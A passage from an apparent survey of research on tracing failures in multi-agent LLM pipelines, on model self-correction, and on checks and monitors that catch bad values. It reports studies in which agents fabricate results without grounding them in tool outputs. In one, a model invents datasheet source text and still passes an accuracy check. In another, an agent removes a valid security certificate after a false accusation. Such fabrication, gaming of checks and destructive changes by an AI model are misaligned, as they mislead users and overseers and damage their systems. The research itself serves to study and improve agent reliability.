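AgentRx (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more information than the trace alone. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as combining a model's judgment with evidence from constraints, which are conditions the run should satisfy.

A useful constraint for the supplier run would require the company name in the register to match the name on the invoice. The run first violates this constraint at step 2, before any payment. The model could then check whether the lookup itself went wrong or received a wrong code. Without such a constraint, the first visible problem is the currency at step 3.

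This approach depends on having the right rules. A rule that the account must accept the currency of the payment would point to step 3 and add no information beyond the error message. The most useful rules compare a value with something that doesn't depend on it, as checks against the totals in the Treasury tables do.

### Training a model to find the step

General models have seldom had practice at finding root causes, so some researchers train a model to do it. Training *AgenTracer* (2025) required thousands of failed runs with known causes, which human annotators couldn't easily supply. Jin and colleagues explain that its developers produced this data partly by fault injection and partly by correcting steps in failed runs and rerunning them to find the step that caused the failure.

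*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer was trained from Qwen3-8B on about 2,500 failures. The training used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers in the right format and gave partial credit for naming a step near the correct one, so the model could learn even when it almost never named the exact step. Before this training, Qwen3-8B found the right step in about 5% of the CaptainAgent runs and 3% of the others. AgenTracer found it in 37% and 21%.

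ReCast has Qwen3.5-27B read the trace and records the model's internal activity at each step, instead of asking it for an answer. A small network then learns to tell root-cause steps from the rest, using both this activity and how far it departs from the average in successful runs. For training, Jin and colleagues built ReCast-2K, a set of 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs.

They also report that the right step was among the network's first five choices in 78% of the CaptainAgent runs in TraceElephant. But random choice was right 12.5% of the time on these runs, so each run probably has only about eight candidate steps, and someone who checked five at random would find the right one more often than not.

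*RecordRoute* (2026) followed in November. It also generates no text, and learns to rank the entries in a trace from their words and characters.

### What artificial errors give away

A trained model can learn to recognize how researchers insert errors instead of learning to trace them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found an example in Who&When Pro. One of its agents plays a text game set in a household and writes down its reasoning before each action. In 310 of 311 runs, the agent stopped writing its reasoning right after the step with the inserted error and never resumed. Someone could therefore find nearly every error in these runs by looking for the last step with reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself.

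Xu and Gao then trained two small Qwen models on these runs. Both found at least 99.7% of the errors, about 41 percentage points more than GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

The wording of the faulty step also revealed the error. A simple classifier that scored each step by its words, without using the other steps, found every error in these runs and 95.2% of those made by a second agent. Some of the inserted mistakes may just be obvious, but either way, a score on this benchmark can't show that a model compared one step with another.

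AFTraj-2K allows a more direct comparison, because it includes both kinds of failure. The table shows how often each method found the right step.

| Method | Injected errors (%) | Natural failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees the words of one step | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 |

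Both trained classifiers did far worse on natural failures than on injected ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since all the programming failures were injected and most of the natural ones came from agent tasks. On agent tasks alone, the first classifier's gap shrank from 46 points to 12.5, but that result is inconclusive because it is based on only 68 runs.

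Even so, these results cast doubt on ReCast's scores of 84% and 91%, since ReCast also learns from internal activity and was trained on runs from the same two benchmarks. Xu and Gao tested neither ReCast nor AgentTrace, but AgentTrace's traces all come from one generator, so it could have the same problem with position that their classifiers have with words.

### Correcting a step and running it again

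The methods so far end with a guess. Ma and colleagues designed DoVer to test the guess by changing the suspected step and letting the agents continue. It works in four stages:

1. A model divides the trace into attempts, starting a new one whenever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names the step that it thinks went wrong.
3. It writes a correction, which can be a new plan or a clearer instruction to one of the agents.
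4. The program restores the state before that step, inserts the correction and runs the agents from there, three times.

If at least two of the three reruns succeed, DoVer counts the guess as confirmed. If the agents carry out the correction but get hardly any closer to the answer, DoVer counts the guess as refuted. In one run, the model's guess was that an agent had failed to find a file of train passenger numbers. The correction told the agent to open the file, which it had already done. It opened the file again and the run still failed, so the problem was elsewhere.

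On the Magentic-One tasks from Who&When, DoVer confirmed about 16% of its guesses and refuted 18%. Most of the others were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. For example, one correction required an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. On easier questions, DoVer confirmed 35% of its guesses, and only 29% were inconclusive.

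A guess about the root cause can be confirmed and still be wrong, because the model that writes the correction sees the right answer to the task and may steer the agents toward that answer. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with methods that criticize the final answer, which rescued none of the failed runs. But they didn't report any reruns without a correction, like the placebo in ReplayRCA, so some of DoVer's successes may be due to chance.

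Rerunning also requires saved states. The published Who&When logs didn't contain them, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and collect new failures. In a pipeline that sends money, a rerun would need a test environment as well.

### When several steps deserve the blame

DoVer grew out of doubts about the labels in Who&When. Ma and colleagues reviewed its 29 runs on questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Some had more than one problem:

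| Reason for doubt | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agents tried several strategies, each with its own mistakes | 9 |
| The labeled step had no clear error | 7 |
| Two agents shared the blame | 5 |

In one run, the coordinating agent told another agent to click a control that didn't exist. The second agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Correcting either mistake might have helped, and the trace doesn't show which one was the root cause.

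GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. The clear cases may also be easier, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that the models are better than their scores suggest. In five of the 15 clear cases, the labeled step is where a content filter blocked a call to the model, so the cause is also the most visible failure.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tanjim et al., 2026) builds its benchmark, MP-Bench, around disagreement among experts. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Because the experts could mark several steps in each run, these figures don't show how often they would disagree about a single root cause.

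MP-Bench asks a model to rank the faulty steps, with the ones that most experts marked at the top. The score is

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $g_i$ is larger the more experts marked the step in position $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining the answers of models from different developers raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

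In and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that models only seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The new score is easier to do well on because it credits a model for finding any of the marked steps, and 0.44 is still far below 1. But a model that offers two or three candidates with reasons is probably more useful to a developer than its step-level accuracy suggests.

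Hou and colleagues argue in *EDGE* that a failed run can contain several real errors, some of which led to others, so naming one leaves the rest unexplained. They used traces with several labeled errors to find which kinds of error tend to follow which. To test a link, they repaired the first error, kept all tool results the same, and checked whether the second error still occurred. Correcting a formatting error, for example, made the agent less likely to lose track of its context later.

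A model that knew these links became better at naming the kinds of error in a trace, but not reliably better at locating them. A model can know that formatting errors often cause trouble later without knowing which of 30 steps contains one. On GAIA traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 33.5 to 42.1 for naming the kinds of error but fell from 35.7 to 30.2 for locating them. It got both right only 15.3% of the time.

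### How doubtful labels affect the scores

Suppose that a share $u$ of the runs has $m$ equally defensible causes, and the label names one of them. An analyst who always picks a defensible cause, choosing at random among them, would have an expected accuracy of

$$1 - u + \frac{u}{m}.$$

With $u = 14/29$, as in the label audit, this comes to 76% if there are two defensible causes and 68% if there are three. If the seven labels without a clear error are wrong, the figure for two causes falls to 64%. So the realistic maximum on these runs may be closer to two thirds than to 100%.

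In LongRCA Bench, two annotators who independently labeled the same run chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed runs that remained ambiguous. If each annotator matches the final label with probability $a$, and two who miss it rarely choose the same wrong step, then $a^2 \approx 0.403$ and $a \approx 0.63$. By this rough estimate, one annotator alone would find about 63% of the causes. The best combination of model and method found 31.5%, so doubtful labels explain only part of the models' poor results.

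Disputed labels matter more when two methods score about the same. ReCast beat its closest rival on Who&When by 5.7 percentage points on the CaptainAgent runs and 9.2 on the Magentic-One runs. These leads amount to about seven runs out of 124 and five out of 58, so relabeling a handful of disputed cases could change the ranking.

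## Whether models correct their own earlier mistakes

An agent that reviews its work mid-run can fix a mistake, but it can also make a correct step wrong. Research on self-correction began with school math and quiz questions, where both outcomes are easy to count.

### Why a second look can make things worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again without any new information. On 200 grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

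Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to stop the model as soon as its answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the five-option multiple-choice questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. This is still weak evidence of self-correction, because the model had up to two more tries, and guessing at random among the remaining options would have raised the score to 87.9%.

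Simple arithmetic shows why a review without the answer key is risky. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $g$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)\,g,$$

which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{g}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

GPT-4's first answers were right on 95.5% of the math problems ($a = 0.955$), or about 21 right answers for every wrong one. A review that fixed half of the wrong answers would therefore lower accuracy if it also spoiled more than 2.4% of the right ones ($h > 0.024$). This limit gets stricter as the accuracy of the first answers rises. With an answer key, the review can leave every right answer unchanged, so $h = 0$.

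Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning from Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. On four of the tasks, human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.87% of cases. When the researchers told models where the mistake was, the models' corrections improved performance on all five tasks and made few right answers wrong.

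GPT-4 scored 52.87% when it judged one step at a time and 39.80% when it read the whole chain at once. But step-by-step checking also made the models more likely to report mistakes in flawless chains, probably because each check is another chance for a false alarm. A model that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will flag at least one step in 45% of flawless 30-step chains.

Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble finding the first error in a student's solution, even when they could compare it with a correct solution.

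In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables self-correction in general tasks. Self-correction did work when the model got reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running its code, or had been trained for it on a large scale. Prompting was enough for a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers have parts the model can check separately.

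Kamoi and colleagues also objected to comparisons in which the model could use a search engine only while correcting its answer. A fairer test would also let it search before its first answer. For the misread invoice, this would mean comparing an agent that rereads the scan during review with one that reads it twice at the start.

### The same mistake in someone else's message

A model may leave a mistake alone because it can't recognize it, or because it never checks. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing an identical mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The blind spot is

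$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}.$$

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when a mistake appeared to be their own than when it appeared to come from someone else. Some of the mistakes were trivial, such as giving 3 as the sum of 1 and 1, so lack of knowledge can't be the main reason.

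Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases when the mistake was in its own reply, and in 79.3% when "Wait" was added. The word seems to prompt a check that the model was already able to do.

The blind spot explains much less about why models miss the mistakes they make naturally. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. So moving a mistake into another message would probably fix only a small share of real failures.

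Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open models and found that the models often corrected them, sometimes without mentioning it, even without special training in long reasoning. One possible reason for the difference is that a model partway through its reasoning has to keep working and may run into the contradiction, while a model that has just stated an answer can stop.

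### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some are slightly better at correcting their own mistakes than the user's. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In the usual collections of example answers, the median answer contains none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170.

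An experiment supports this explanation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot on math tests by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with math. The model seems to have learned the habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning can teach the same habit because it often rewards a correct final answer even when the model made a mistake and fixed it along the way. Human-written examples usually leave out such corrections. A model can also acquire the habit without reinforcement learning of its own, by imitating a model that was trained with it. Two Llama models trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, one such model, had a blind spot 84.1% smaller on average than that of the models they started from.

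All of these tests use mistakes that a model can find by rechecking its reasoning. Such mistakes make up a large share of errors in math but a small share of errors in tool pipelines. A model can work out that 5 × 16 isn't 96, but it can't use reasoning alone to recover a character that appears only in the scan.

### Flagging an error without improving the answer

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the kinds of message an agent receives. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier thoughts and kept only tasks in which the model continued for two turns without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in the agent's memory.

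The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items each. A separate language model judged whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows the percentage of responses that did so in seven of the combinations.

| Model and task | Own thought only | User message | Calculator result | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
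| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, math | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), math | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), math | 53 | 50 | 53 | 83 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside role raised the rate significantly, and the best role raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 results remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The other two combinations already had high rates without any change of role. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1 identified the false claim in all 57 trials, so its rate could not rise.

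When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim as another of the model's own thoughts, Qwen2.5-72B flagged it in 23% of cases, compared with 70% when the claim appeared as a memory entry. Drawing attention to the claim therefore doesn't explain the higher rate for the memory entry. When they warned the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, the flagging rate fell to 3%.

But flagging an error is different from getting the answer right. In the math tests, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama reached the right final answer in 77% and 70% of cases without any outside role, because they often recalculated without mentioning the false claim. With the outside roles, their accuracy ranged from 57% to 87%. Llama flagged the error most often with the memory entry, but it also got the fewest answers right in that condition. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant, though with 30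 items, three answers shift accuracy by ten points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

Flagging an error can still matter in a pipeline, where other steps may already have used the wrong value. An agent that recalculates 5 × 16 without mentioning the earlier mistake may give the right answer but leave the wrong result in the trace, where another agent could use it. Explicitly rejecting that result at least identifies the value that needs replacing.

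Developers couldn't apply the method directly, because it relied on the researchers knowing which claim was false. The researchers also didn't repeat any true claims in this way, so it isn't clear how often models would reject those. Using the method on every intermediate result could therefore cause a lot of harm through $h$.

The results seem to conflict with evidence that agents accept wrong tool results too readily, but the conditions differed. In a related test on tasks the models could already solve, they adopted a false claim from an outside role at most 3.3% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B adopted one from its own thoughts about 83% of the time. These models were explicitly asked to audit their reasoning and could check the claim themselves. An agent that calls a tool usually needs an answer it doesn't have, and nobody asks it to audit the result.

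Instructions strongly affect whether a model adopts an error. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory entry as true without verifying it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70%. The source of the error also matters. Llama flagged a false claim far more often when it came from a user message than when it came from a calculator.

### Mistakes that agents fix during a run

For their dataset ReInBench, Duan and colleagues found 1,403 naturally occurring errors in 1,259 runs of agents that browse the web and use desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of these errors without outside help. GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3 Flash proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

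| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors | Fixed by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

GPT-5's low recovery rate can't be fairly compared with the other models' rates. GPT-5 worked on different tasks through a different program, and its traces don't include screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

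Successful corrections came after a median of two steps in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent fixed the error without visibly recognizing it.

These figures also give some idea of the correction rate $c$ in the two-state chain, and they suggest that a single constant rate is too simple. In the desktop tasks, agents fixed roughly 27% of all errors within two steps. If they had kept fixing the remaining errors at that rate, only about 4% would have been left after 20 steps, but they never fixed 45%. Some runs ended too early for a correction, but agents seem to fix many errors almost at once and to be much less likely to fix the others later. If so, they would often fail to fix an upstream error whose symptom appears many steps later.

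Whether a run succeeded depended on whether the agent fixed all of its errors. The comparison covers 727 runs with at least one error.

| Errors the agent fixed | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

This comparison doesn't show that fixing only some errors is useless, because the middle group probably has harder tasks. A run in that group must contain at least two errors, while a run in either of the other groups may contain only one. Difficulty may also explain part of the advantage of the runs in which the agent fixed every labeled error. Even among those runs, 40% of tasks failed, so recovering from every labeled error doesn't guarantee a correct result.

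After agents had fixed one error, they fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what they learned from the first correction, but some types of error may be easier to fix than others.

The errors in ReInBench include typing into the wrong field, using a wrong file path, misreading the task and repeating an action that makes no progress. ReInBench doesn't break these errors down by type or have a separate category for wrong data from an earlier step. Many of its errors produce visible feedback. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site. But a wrong supplier code from an earlier step wouldn't look out of place on the next screen. The 52% overall recovery rate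 is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for upstream data errors, which is probably lower.

### When a correction damages good work

An agent can also correct something that was never wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested this on 365 tasks in which an agent's work had already passed a check. A message or file then contained a false claim that this work had caused a later problem. The workspace contained the reasons for the original decision, but the facts needed to settle the dispute were in a system the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

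The share of runs in which the agent damaged the work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.66% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.20%. The researchers measured damage by replaying the events that depended on the work. In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed but removed the certificate anyway, which cut off all secure connections to the site.

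Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already found and cited the evidence in favor of the existing work, as in about 59% of Claude Opus 5's damaging runs. As with the misprinted Treasury tables, agents sometimes found the right evidence but didn't act on it.

Mao and colleagues conclude that agents protect work they have just finished less well than work they inherit from an earlier session. Their results are mixed. Agents used the evidence available to them less well when they had just done the work, but the average damage was about one point lower on a 100-point scale. The program around the model also matters. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another agent program.

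Users can make the same kind of false accusation unintentionally when a pipeline fails. If a report shows a wrong total, a user may blame the spreadsheet formula even though the error came from a misread invoice. An agent that accepts this explanation might change a correct formula to produce the expected total, leaving the original error in place and adding a new one.

A rule that required new, checkable evidence before any reversal lowered the damage rate from 41.9% to 13.2%, averaged over two models in four agent programs. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have done perfectly. The results don't show how often the rule would prevent a necessary correction.

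Reflecting more often doesn't necessarily help either. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared two Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on tasks such as booking flights and processing returns. One used ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result, and the other used Reflexion, which adds written reflection on failures. The ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults (80.9%) and the Reflexion agent from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Faults also lowered overall performance by 7.5% for the ReAct agent and 10.0% for the Reflexion agent.

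This is weak evidence against reflection. If the faults were independent, a recovery gap this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The test had only 20 tasks, and the recovery figures seem to cover only faults with an explicit error message, such as timeouts. An agent that receives a timeout mostly needs to try again, so it has little to reflect on. Still, the result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that earlier gains from Reflexion depended on knowing whether the answer was right.

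### When self-correction works

Self-correction works best when checking an answer is easier than getting it right the first time and the agent already has the information it needs to check. For example, a reasoning model can find an arithmetic mistake by recalculating, and an agent that enters text in the wrong field can see the error on the next screen. In both cases the correct value is still available, and the agent can usually fix the mistake before many later steps depend on it.

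For other mistakes, the agent needs a signal from outside its own reasoning, and the earlier formula shows how much such a signal can help. Suppose 2% of the values in a pipeline are wrong, and a reviewing model fixes half of the wrong values it looks at. If it reviews every value, it adds more errors than it fixes once it spoils more than about 1% of the right ones. If a separate check, such as comparing each value with its table's totals, first flags 80% of the wrong values and 1% of the right ones, about 62% of the flagged values are wrong. A model that reviews only those could spoil up to about 82% of the right values among them without adding more errors than it fixes.

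These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same model can be a poor critic of its own work in general and a useful one after a specific warning. The warning has to be reliable, because an agent that acts on a false warning without checking it will damage good work.

The agent must also have access to the source of the wrong value and go back to it, which the agents in RITE rarely did.

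## Checks and repairs that act on the source of an error

Developers can build checks into the pipeline that don't depend on the agent noticing a problem. They can check a value when it enters, when a later step uses it, or just before the agent answers. If a run has already failed, a repair program can diagnose the failure and start the agent again. Catching an error early leaves the least work to redo, but there is also less information at that point to check the value against.

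### When a value enters the pipeline

A schema check tests whether a result has the right fields and data types. It would reject a supplier record without an account number, but it would accept either 88-114 or B8-114, since both are text. The developer could require the code to start with a letter, but this would also reject the genuine supplier registered as 88-114.

A range check tests whether a number lies between two limits. With an upper limit of €10,000, it would stop a €4,200 invoice total that OCR had misread as €42,000, but not one misread as €4,800. Lowering the upper limit would catch more errors but also stop more genuine large invoices.

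A cross-check against an independent figure, such as a table's total, is stronger than either. Some identifiers have built-in checks, such as the two check digits in an international bank account number, which expose any single wrong digit. A plain supplier code has no check digits, so the best check is still whether the company names on the invoice and in the register match.

A second reading means running OCR again, ideally with a different program or a sharper image. It helps only if the two readings tend to fail in different ways, which the repeated attempts in the Treasury benchmark did not.

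### Recording where a value came from

A provenance record shortens the search for an error's source once someone suspects a value, though it doesn't show that the value is wrong. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook, used by both people and agents, that attaches a source record to every value. If a program read the value from a file, the record names the file, the program, its version and the field. Other values are labeled "Derived", "Manual" or "Unknown". If someone edits a value that a program had read, its label changes to "Manual", but the notebook keeps a note of the original program.

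The notebook can also rerun each reading program on the stored file and flag any value that has changed. Rerunning the same OCR program on the supplier's invoice would produce 88-114 again. An upgraded version might read B8-114, and the notebook would then flag that value.

Records of this kind can help trace errors both backward and forward. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that can list everything an output depends on and every run that a faulty input affected. The second list helps identify work to redo, because other payments may have used the same wrong code. The system also marks whether it observed a link during the run or inferred it afterward. *VeriGraph* (2026) extends the links to the agent's conclusions, so an auditor can trace a sentence in the final report back through calculations to the raw data. In their survey of provenance, Wang and colleagues recommend separate entries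 for a tool call and its output. A record of the supplier run could then mark the OCR text as wrong, but not the decision to use OCR.

A record of sources is more reliable when a program logs each call than when a model is asked for its sources, because the model has to reconstruct them. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested model-written citations by asking the model the same question again with only the cited text. For roughly half of the citations, the model no longer gave the same answer. Passing this test shows only that the cited text is enough to produce the answer, so a line of OCR output with the code 88-114 would pass even if the OCR had misread the code.

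*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) checks whether provenance survives each hand-off between agents. An output passes only if it is in the right format and keeps the claim's support status, source, evidence and history of earlier hand-offs. The check compares these with what the agent received, without reassessing whether the evidence supports the claim. It also scores each stage separately. If 95% of outputs pass at each of five stages and the failures are independent, only about 77% of claims keep a complete record through all five.

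### When a later step uses the value

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses a program to learn rules from runs without faults, because writing them by hand for hundreds of tools is slow. The program keeps a rule only if it held in every example.

| Rule | Minimum evidence | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats the value in the request | 2 calls | The result is for a different flight number |
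| A number is positive | 3 results | A price below zero |
| A field has one of a few known values | 4 results, at most 8 values | An unknown currency |
| Two numbers follow a fixed linear formula | 4 results | A subtotal that no longer fits the number of items |
| One date never comes after another | 2 results | A return before the departure |

The program also learns which fields and data types each tool normally returns. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the rule and lists tools that could supply the information again, including the original one. The agent can ignore the note.

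The main test used 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults and four models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and Max. The notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 tasks with the notes, up from 5 without them. All of these agents already had the ToolMaze prompt that warns about unexpected data.

The list of tools seems to have produced most of the improvement. In a separate test with 114 pairs of runs, agents completed 29 tasks without notes, 30 with a general warning on every result, and 43 with the same warning plus the list of tools. Naming the broken rule brought no measurable benefit over a general warning, though the test could easily have missed a difference of less than 18 points. An agent that doubts a value may therefore benefit more from being told where to look than from an explanation.

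The rules often miss errors inside plausible strings. Panthi and Abdelfattah built eight new faults from incidents that Wu had documented in a personal assistant. The author of these faults hadn't seen the rules. The program detected 46% of the faults with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 45% with V4 Pro. In the Flash runs, it caught 25 of 30 violations visible in structured values (83%), but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible strings (22%).

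Two of the eight faults resemble errors described earlier. When the fault replaced one reference number with another, as in the supplier run, the program detected 1 of 9 cases with each model. It detected none of the 8 truncated results. A lookup for 88-114 returns the record for 88-114, so the result satisfies the rule about repeating the request. The program could still catch the wrong supplier by luck. If every supplier in its examples had a euro account, it would flag the yen account as an unknown currency one step before the first payment, but its note would point to the currency rather than the code.

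The same experiment shows why a rise in completed tasks does not fully measure how well such a check works. The researchers could trace the altered value in 122 of the runs without notes. In 27 of these, the value reached a later tool call or the final answer, yet 17 of those 27 runs still passed the benchmark. The true number of affected runs may be higher, because the researchers searched only for exact copies of distinctive strings.

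### Before the agent answers

Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents in RetryRealistic a supervisor, which they call the Monitor. After the first visible error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews every step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times in a run. Before the agent submits its answer, the Monitor applies four checks:

1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
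2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to state its result and tries again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the program calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ.
4. **Drift.** In the remaining cases, Claude checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

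A total is recomputed before the grounding check can flag it, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. The agent can revise a flagged answer once, so a false alarm adds an attempt but doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong result.

The table gives the share of runs in percent. The middle column is a version that used only the three checks done by code.

| Outcome | No Monitor | Without the drift check | All four checks |
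|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all faults | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabrication, all faults | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Fabrication, partial data | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

The Monitor helped much less when a tool returned only part of the data. When the agent that received half of the rows reports 32,000 dollars as the total revenue, the program adds up the same rows, also gets 32,000, and accepts the answer. The step-by-step review doesn't help either, because it starts only after a visible error. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted. To catch the mistake, it would need a row count from the source, or some other figure that the truncated file can't supply.

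Part of the overall gain may come from the supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, being stronger than any of the agents it supervised. Its instructions also described how to respond to the kinds of fault used in the test. The two Llama agents gained about 20 points in correct answers and DeepSeek-V4 gained 6. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 5.7 points, although it also fabricated less. Some of these losses may come from false alarms. For example, the recomputing check misread tasks that asked for a converted total and rejected some correct answers.

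An early version of the Monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones. Tambi and colleagues saw a related problem with the Treasury questions, where a language model given the correct answers still accepted 32 wrong ones. Most of these were off by one digit, so code is the better choice for comparing two numbers.

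A grounding check would have been useful for Grok 4.7 in that benchmark. In about half of its failures, the figures in its reply did not appear in anything it had read. It also gave four correct answers whose figures did not appear in any tool output, and a grader that checks only the final number can't distinguish these from careful work.

### Right values from a faulty process

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent at the chip maker Infineon that extracts values from datasheets, the documents that specify electronic components. During development, a Qwen model invented the source text and passed the accuracy check on every claim without opening any datasheets. A setting meant to enforce the format of the final answer had prevented the model from writing tool calls.

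The values were right, but the same process would probably produce wrong ones for a component that the model didn't remember. Ye and Lin therefore added two rules based only on the log of tool calls. One flags an extraction if the agent never navigated the document. The other flags it if the agent navigated the document but never searched the full text or extracted a table, which it would need to do to verify the value.

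The rules flagged all 50 runs with planted faults and none of 207 ordinary extractions with correct values. Catching the planted faults is very little evidence that the rules work, because the researchers created those faults by removing exactly the tools that the rules look for. The 207 extractions also cover only 25 claims, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 11% per claim.

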